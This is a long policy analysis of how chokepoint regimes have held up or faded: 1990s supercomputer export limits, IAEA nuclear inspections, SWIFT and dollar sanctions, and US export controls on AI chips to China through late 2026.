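In the mid-1990s, linking computers into a cluster worked well only for some problems. Computers searching for an encryption key can each try different keys without communicating. In a weather model, each computer needs results from the others before it can continue, so a slow network slows them all down. In one experiment described in the 1995 study, 16 IBM workstations, rated at about 40 MTOPS each, ran a weather model four times more slowly than a single 500 MTOPS Cray processor, even though their combined nominal rating was higher.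 For this reason, the study did not let clusters set the lower end of its range.

Five years later, the networks were much better. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the president had just announced. One Indian centre that advertised clusters was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers who might divert equipment to weapons programmes.

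The limit on single machines could fairly be called "ineffective" as a way to keep a given amount of computing power out of a country, but less so for problems that clusters still handled badly. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. The limit could therefore still slow a foreign laboratory's work, even if it could no longer stop it.

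### GAO's other objections

GAO also criticised MTOPS as a measure. Experts convened by the Defense Department in 1997 had found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two, and they expected the error to grow. This was proxy drift, as with the 40-bit limit on encryption keys.

The president's justifications to Congress were thin as well. The law required them to cover every potential military use of the computers newly freed from controls. A government-sponsored study listed 172 military applications running on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's August 2000 report mentioned 22. GAO found that the report did not assess how any of those uses would affect national security.

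GAO collected a dozen ideas for improvement, including counting processors, timing a standard program and tying the limit to a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. A Commerce Department advisory committee had examined three replacements for MTOPS, and none would have dealt with clusters. The Commerce and Defense departments broadly accepted GAO's technical findings but refused its request for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the matter.

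By 2002, within three years of the rules covering a desktop computer, the limit had risen too fast. The government had based the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS partly on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO found that the government had not fully justified the increase, and only one of the ten companies it surveyed had such a server, according to IT World Canada.

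### Weighted teraflops

Computer companies wanted Congress to repeal the 1998 law's controls, but the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003, as McLoughlin and Fergusson report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). The government instead replaced MTOPS with a measure from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new measure into effect in the United States with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

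The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second (teraflops). It multiplies each processor's speed by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional Cray machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a machine built from non-vector processors could reach 2.5 teraflops before it needed a licence.

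This better described the machines that were hardest to replace. But it still rated a computer as the manufacturer sold it, so a buyer could link several together afterwards. The government also had to keep raising the limit. It did so again in 2016, after the president had sent Congress the report that the 1998 law still required, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

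### What the controls achieved

The best evidence that the controls worked comes from before MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War, and called the policy effective "beyond reasonable expectations". The most powerful computer that the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million floating-point operations a second, while the American Cray-1, from 1976, had a peak of 160 million. The controls don't fully explain that lead, because the Soviet Union was also bad at making chips.

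The controls also encouraged other countries to build their own machines. India bought a Cray for its weather bureau in 1986, but the conditions of the sale kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, frustrated by this and by the cost of foreign machines, used Western processors that anyone could buy to build the Param 8600, which they introduced in 1992. Indian developers later installed more than 30 Param systems at home and abroad, including in Russia.

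By 1995, Western machines that were too common to control had overtaken most of these national projects. The controls had worked well for about four decades, while supercomputers were large, rare and sold directly by a few companies. The controls lost most of their effect during the 1990s, when manufacturers began to build fast computers from the chips used in ordinary computers.

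## Which chokepoints have lasted?

Wiretap law, packet inspection and the export controls on encryption and fast computers all lost much of their reach when the technology changed. These failures alone can't show that the change was the cause, because other regimes may have been through similar changes and still worked. Two candidates are the inspection of nuclear material and Western control over international payments. Both have failed badly at times but have lasted for decades, probably because the alternatives are expensive and most countries and banks gain from taking part.

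### What nuclear inspectors count

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share, usually to around 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a chemical plant has to extract it from the used fuel. These specialised facilities are the chokepoint, because nobody can make the material for a bomb without some of them.

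The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to declare their nuclear material to the agency. Each facility keeps accounts of what it holds, and inspectors compare these with their own measurements. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to cheat, such as swapping real fuel for dummies or borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors leave.

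The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a country would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts, assuming the country has already built and tested the necessary factories.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
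| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

IAEA inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody could remove a significant quantity between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Energy Department uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* that the agency should cut its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold.

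The critics may well be right that the figures were too high to begin with, but that is a different problem from proxy drift. The uranium figures have stood since 1980, whereas the United States had to keep raising its limit on the speed of exported computers. A better bomb design can use less plutonium, but plutonium itself is no more explosive than it was in 1980.

### When enrichment became easier to hide

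The factories have changed much more than the material. For decades after the Second World War, the main American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long. A centrifuge plant, which spins the gas in fast rotors, can be much smaller and needs roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same work. Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and declared it to the IAEA in 2009 only after Western intelligence agencies had found it.

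But Iraq had already shown that a country could hide enrichment without modern technology. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme. Its main enrichment method used giant magnets, which the United States had also used in the 1940s and then given up as inefficient. Iraq had also begun work on centrifuges. IAEA inspectors had been visiting the research centre at Tuwaitha for years while some of the secret work went on in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had accounted for all the declared material.

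In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began Programme 93+2, a review of how to check that a country's declaration of its nuclear material was complete as well as correct. The agency could introduce some new checks under its existing powers, such as testing dust for traces of uranium at places it already inspected. Others needed new consent from each country, so in 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

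The IAEA then closed another gap. Countries with very little nuclear material could sign a protocol that suspended most inspections. In 2005 the agency's board called this a weakness and tightened the text, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about countries that keep the old version. Fifteen countries still had it at the end of 2024.

By 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency had concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries was in peaceful use, according to a European Union statement to its board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026). The agency was still evaluating another 63 countries that had adopted the Additional Protocol. The protocol greatly extends the regime, but agreeing on its text took six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and countries can still refuse it.

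### Where nuclear inspection failed

Nuclear inspectors count material, so knowledge can still spread. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He later ran a network that sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American and British intelligence, not the IAEA, uncovered the network, and in 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy.

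In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors showed that North Korea had probably extracted more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency could detect the cheating and report it to the UN Security Council, but had no power to stop it.

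Iran is the largest current failure. The European Union told the board that in June 2025 Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of that was at 60 per cent, it contained 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in.

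Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Centrifuges are part of the reason, because a plant that uses them is much easier to hide than a diffusion plant half a mile long. But the inspections stopped because of a war, and Iran refused to resume them afterwards.

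Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Inspection doesn't account for all of the difference, because many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one or had American protection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has large gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and inspectors check only particular facilities and material there (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises choose which of their sites to open to inspectors.

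### How SWIFT and the dollar became chokepoints

When a bank in India sends dollars to a bank in Brazil, it sends the instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels owned by its member banks. The money usually moves between dollar accounts that the two banks hold at American banks, which is called dollar clearing. SWIFT's records can therefore show who is paying whom, while the American banks can refuse to pay.

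SWIFT became dominant because banks found it useful. They had been sending payment instructions by telex, which was slow and insecure. In the early 1970s the bank now called Citibank developed a replacement and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its rivals didn't want to depend on a competitor, so they built SWIFT together. Farrell and Newman record that about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it by 2016.

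In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records. SWIFT refused, saying that, like a telephone company, it only carried messages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. European politicians objected when they found out, but Farrell and Newman think European governments quietly approved as long as the Americans shared what they learned.

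The United States can use its power over dollar clearing more independently, because the accounts are on its own territory. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Few large banks could survive without access to dollars, so most follow American sanctions even when their own governments disagree.

### Cutting off Iran and Russia

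In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The European Union, also worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving the banks in March, and SWIFT disconnected them. Restoring access became one of Iran's main demands in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

Farrell and Newman attribute the 2012 cut-off to pressure from both sides of the Atlantic. They doubt that the EU would have acted without American prodding, and think the United States might have struggled against united European opposition. The second cut-off tested whether the United States could prevail over European objections. President Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018, and the United States again threatened SWIFT with sanctions. SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks even though the EU objected. France,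 Germany and Britain then set up a company, INSTEX, to trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

Russia had more warning. Western politicians talked of cutting it off from SWIFT in 2014, after it seized Crimea, and the Russian central bank began to build its own messaging system. President Putin said that year that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". After the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March and three more in June, including Sberbank, the biggest. The EU left Gazprombank connected because European countries were still paying for Russian gas.

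### China's alternative

China's central bank launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) for payments in yuan on 8 October 2015 (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2025). According to People's Daily Online's *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (2026), a state media report, by the end of August 2026 CIPS had 1,853 participants, and about 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions were making payments through it. Only 211 of the participants connect directly, and the others go through them.

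The system handled an average of 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) a day in March 2026, a fifth more than a year earlier, according to FXC Intelligence (2026), a payments data company. The rise followed American attacks on Iran and reports of more oil sales in yuan. By May the daily average had fallen to 674 billion yuan.

CIPS is only partly a substitute for SWIFT, because it still sends many of its messages over SWIFT. It is also much smaller. CIPS made about 36,000 payments a day in March, while SWIFT was already carrying some 18 million messages a day in 2016. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one payment can take several messages and many SWIFT messages aren't payments. According to FXC Intelligence, the yuan accounted for less than 3 per cent of payments through SWIFT in June 2026 and the dollar for 51 per cent. China is also developing cross-border payments in digital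 yuan, and signed up 26 financial institutions in June. But The Next Web's *China signs up 26 financial institutions for digital-yuan cross-border payments* calls the digital yuan's total use a "rounding error" beside conventional cross-border payments.

These comparisons probably understate what CIPS can do for a country under sanctions. Iran and Russia need a system that lets them sell oil and buy machinery, even if not everybody uses it, and China can provide that. But large Chinese banks also need dollars. In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry, and many Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, whatever system carried them.

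### What the lasting regimes had in common

The table compares the two lasting regimes with the four that lost much of their reach. Six cases can't prove much, particularly since the factors were chosen after the outcomes were known. American power doesn't distinguish the two groups, because the United States also backed the export controls that failed.

| Factor | Wiretaps, packet inspection, encryption and computer controls | Nuclear material | SWIFT and the dollar | Support from the cases |
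|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or copyable | Encryption is copyable; computers are physical | Material is physical; designs are copyable | Software is copyable; the membership is not | Weak, because the cases conflict |
| Cost of an alternative | Low or falling | Very high | High, because others must switch too | Good, from all six |
| States that must agree | One for wiretaps, several for computers | Nearly all | The US and EU for SWIFT; the US for dollars | No clear pattern |
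| Who gains from staying inside | Mostly the authorities | Most member countries | Nearly all banks | Fair, from both lasting regimes |
| Can widen its own scope | Wiretap law did, once | Yes, in 1997 and 2005 | Yes, through new sanctions | Mainly the nuclear case |

The best-supported explanation is that chokepoints last when the alternatives are difficult or expensive, partly because that difficulty and expense changed while some of the regimes were running. The controls on computers weakened as fast machines became cheaper and easier to build. Packet inspection also supports this explanation, since China kept much of its control by making it hard for people to use anything the filter couldn't read. A secret enrichment programme still takes a government many years and a great deal of money, and the government risks being bombed.

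A chokepoint's physical form seems to matter only when it makes the chokepoint hard to replace. Supercomputers were as physical as uranium, but the controls on them still faded. SWIFT is mostly software, and China and Russia have each built their own version, but they can't copy the network of 11,000 institutions that already use SWIFT.

Members of the two lasting regimes also get something in return. Countries that accept nuclear inspections can buy reactors and fuel more easily, and they learn whether their neighbours are keeping the rules. A bank in SWIFT can reach almost any other bank. Telephone users got nothing from being easy to tap, and software companies lost sales by obeying the encryption rules. These benefits are hard to separate from the difficulty of leaving, since a member that leaves loses them. They can also shrink if governments use the chokepoint too often. Farrell and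 Newman expected the greatest danger to come from American allies, because they control other hubs or could build their own.

There is no sign that a regime lasts longer when fewer states have to agree. Wiretap law needed only one government, while nuclear inspection needs nearly all of them. A small group can, however, act faster, as the United States and the EU did against Iran in 2012.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is the main evidence for letting a regime widen its own scope. SWIFT is a weaker example, because the new powers came from American and European law and SWIFT had resisted them. The FCC's extension of wiretap law to broadband in 2005 is a counterexample, since it brought the new networks under the law just before encryption made much of their traffic unreadable. The IAEA's problem was easier in one respect, because its inspectors had been looking in too few places and could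 still measure what they found when they looked in more.

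## How well do controls on AI chips hold?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, and the controls help maintain this gap because China can't yet make enough good chips of its own. But Chinese companies have had some access to powerful chips from the start. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, redesigned products to stay under the limits, smugglers brought chips in, and Chinese companies rented chips in other countries, which the rules largely didn't cover until November 2026.

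### Why regulators chose chips

In 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued for overseeing AI through its hardware, based on four properties of compute. Outsiders can detect it, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. Sellers can withhold it, because a chip can be in only one place at a time. Regulators can measure it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed. Finally, very few companies can make the chips.

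Some of these advantages weaken after the first sale. A single AI chip fits in hand luggage, so it is easier to hide than a large data centre. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a buyer in China, but it may not find out if a buyer in Malaysia resells the servers. Although Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, it needs to send somebody to check how many are still in the customer's building.

### Where the supply chain is narrowest

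In an AI chip, logic dies, the pieces of silicon that calculate, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data. Thousands of tiny wires in a base called an interposer connect the dies to the memory. This description comes from a 2026 study of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, by the research group Epoch AI.

A few companies control the hardest steps in making AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make Nvidia's logic dies, and also does much of the packaging that joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

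China is weakest in printing circuits and making memory. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older ones. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own advanced printing machines until after 2030. No Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume by late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

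The United States needs Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean cooperation to control all of these steps. China has chokepoints of its own. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors, but China as dominant in critical raw materials. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which many industries need, and suspended them the next month in a truce with Washington.

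### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition addressed a weakness of the MTOPS formula from the 1990s, which had given little weight to communication between processors. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, so a slow connection leaves them idle.

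Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia reduced the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the calculating speed the same, and sold the result to China as the A800. It later did the same with its much faster H100, creating the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s.

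The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The new main test was total processing performance (TPP), still calculated as speed multiplied by bit length. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it communicated with other chips.

BIS also worried that buyers would combine several smaller chips to replace a large one, so it added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 fell under the strict controls if its density was at least 5.92. BIS created a middle band between these chips and the unrestricted ones for chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

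| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Caught by the 2022 rule |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed until the 2023 rule |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Allowed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Designed to fit the 2023 rule |

The H20 fell just below the middle band on both measures. It was a poor chip for training, with about a seventh of the H100's calculating speed. But the 2023 tests left out memory, and the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100 could. Inference depends heavily on memory speed because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly, so the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

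The 2023 limit also covered the RTX 4090, a video game graphics card, as an earlier rule had covered the Power Mac G4. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a slightly slower version. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly models it had weakened to meet the rules. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

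### Tightening and loosening since 2025

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration tried to extend chip licensing to the whole world with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Close allies could have bought chips freely, most other countries could have bought them up to a cap, and countries such as China could have bought almost none. These tiers resembled the ones for computer exports in 1996. American companies and several allies objected, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

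The new administration also changed its policy on weaker chips. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the H20 to China, which had already imported almost $18 billion worth, but it relented in July. China then restricted H20 imports. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and more than six times the H20's computing speed.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but it now considered applications case by case if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule thus limited memory speed, which had made the H20 so useful, but set the limit high enough to allow a far more powerful chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia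 market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, Chinese companies had to wait several months before they could order the H200, and could then order it only for specific institutions and uses.

Nvidia had launched newer chips by then, but the H200 was far from obsolete. Of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025, 18 mainly used chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Goodman and colleagues judge whether a computer limit is workable by what buyers can get anyway. By that test, there was still room to control the H200, because Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the calculating speed of an H100.

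In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries. Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a data centre in another country. The licence requirement stopped a Chinese company from buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore without a licence, but the company could still rent them from somebody else.

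### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips in Malaysia. Its engineers send their data and programs over the internet to a data centre there, then download the finished weights. This remote access bypasses the export controls because no chip enters China.

American law allowed this because it controlled the shipment of objects. In January 2009 BIS advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The advice was reasonable when companies mostly rented computers to host websites or run office software. By the time the chip controls began in 2022, renting was an ordinary way to train an AI model.

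BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The centre's owner also needs a licence if it starts serving such a customer later. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

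"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 can do 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, so the limit is about 220 B300s. As with the old computer limits, a fixed limit will cover installations with fewer chips as chips improve.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres as one if they share resources over a network as a unified whole. The rule's strength will therefore depend partly on how well developers can train a model across separate sites. The law firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so companies may challenge those statements in court.

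The rule relies on data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. That is harder than checking where a chip is being shipped, particularly if the customer is a new company with an unfamiliar parent. Data centres may also have to know what customers are doing, because BIS exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, and these can run on the same chips as a language model.

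BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The new requirement is a smaller version of the Biden rule's worldwide licensing, which the same document formally repealed.

| Date | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
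| October 2022 | Limits on speed and connection together | Chips suited to training large models |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | Chips with slower connections |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing, never enforced | Diversion through other countries |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20, lifted in July | A chip designed to fit the 2023 rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | None; this loosened the controls |
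| May 2026 | Guidance on foreign subsidiaries | Purchases by Chinese companies abroad |
| November 2026 | Limits on rented access, five more countries | Renting and diversion |

### How many chips do smugglers move?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's total compute. The estimate has a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million and excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

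Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false, then raised it on the assumption that outsiders had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000.

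Other researchers have published similar figures, but the estimates partly build on one another, so their agreement provides less evidence than independent estimates would. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of the same model for its count of dealers.

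Customs records are a separate source of evidence on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large fits the other evidence of smuggling.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, shows how difficult it is to track chips after a sale. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found equipment containing about 86,000. Investigators suspect that some of the remaining 50,000 went to China, but nobody has established where they are.

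The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. The United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. One of the six belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). American companies now need a licence to sell to any of the seven, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security will probably refuse. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

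Prosecutors have more often pursued smaller companies and individual employees. They have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In the largest case, employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through another company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, but Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of all the chips went there.

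### What China can make for itself

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's study of the company, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main shortage, and the table shows how Epoch AI thinks the company is getting round it.

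| Huawei chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China makes in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

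Huawei compares better in some other ways. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one system, whereas Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. After that, the speed of Huawei's chips will limit it more than the number it can make.

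Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 per cent. Chinese chips are therefore replacing Nvidia's in large numbers, but they replace much less of the computing power.

### Checking where a chip is

If officials can't keep track of chips after a sale, the chips themselves might help. The simplest proposal is location verification. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. For a round trip of *t* milliseconds:

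distance ≤ 300 km × *t* ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in four milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. But a smuggler can only delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away.

The method fails if somebody copies the secret key, since another machine near the server could then answer for a chip that is really in China. The key is hard to protect because the person holding the chip may be the smuggler, with plenty of time and equipment. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used cheap equipment to extract the keys Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are running securely.

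Location verification is the closest to practical use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in, using security features in its existing products. Installation was optional, so the software would help an honest data centre operator check its stock but wouldn't catch one who was reselling chips.

Other proposals would build the controls into the chip itself. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence, or it might connect at full speed only to an approved group of other chips. With the second control, a company could sell chips that handle small jobs but that buyers couldn't easily combine to train a large model. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argue that many chips already have some of the necessary features, but that engineers would have to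 make those features much harder to tamper with. Built-in controls would do little about the millions of chips Nvidia has already sold.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, make companies report signs of diversion, and require the department to study stronger mechanisms. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by a large majority in January 2026, would write control over rented computing into law. BIS made its November rule under its existing powers, so a later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one withdrew the Biden rule. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

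### Would tracking make chips less secure?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had "backdoor" risks, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or remote off-switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued publicly against adding any. He said hackers could exploit them too, and cited the failure of the Clipper chip.

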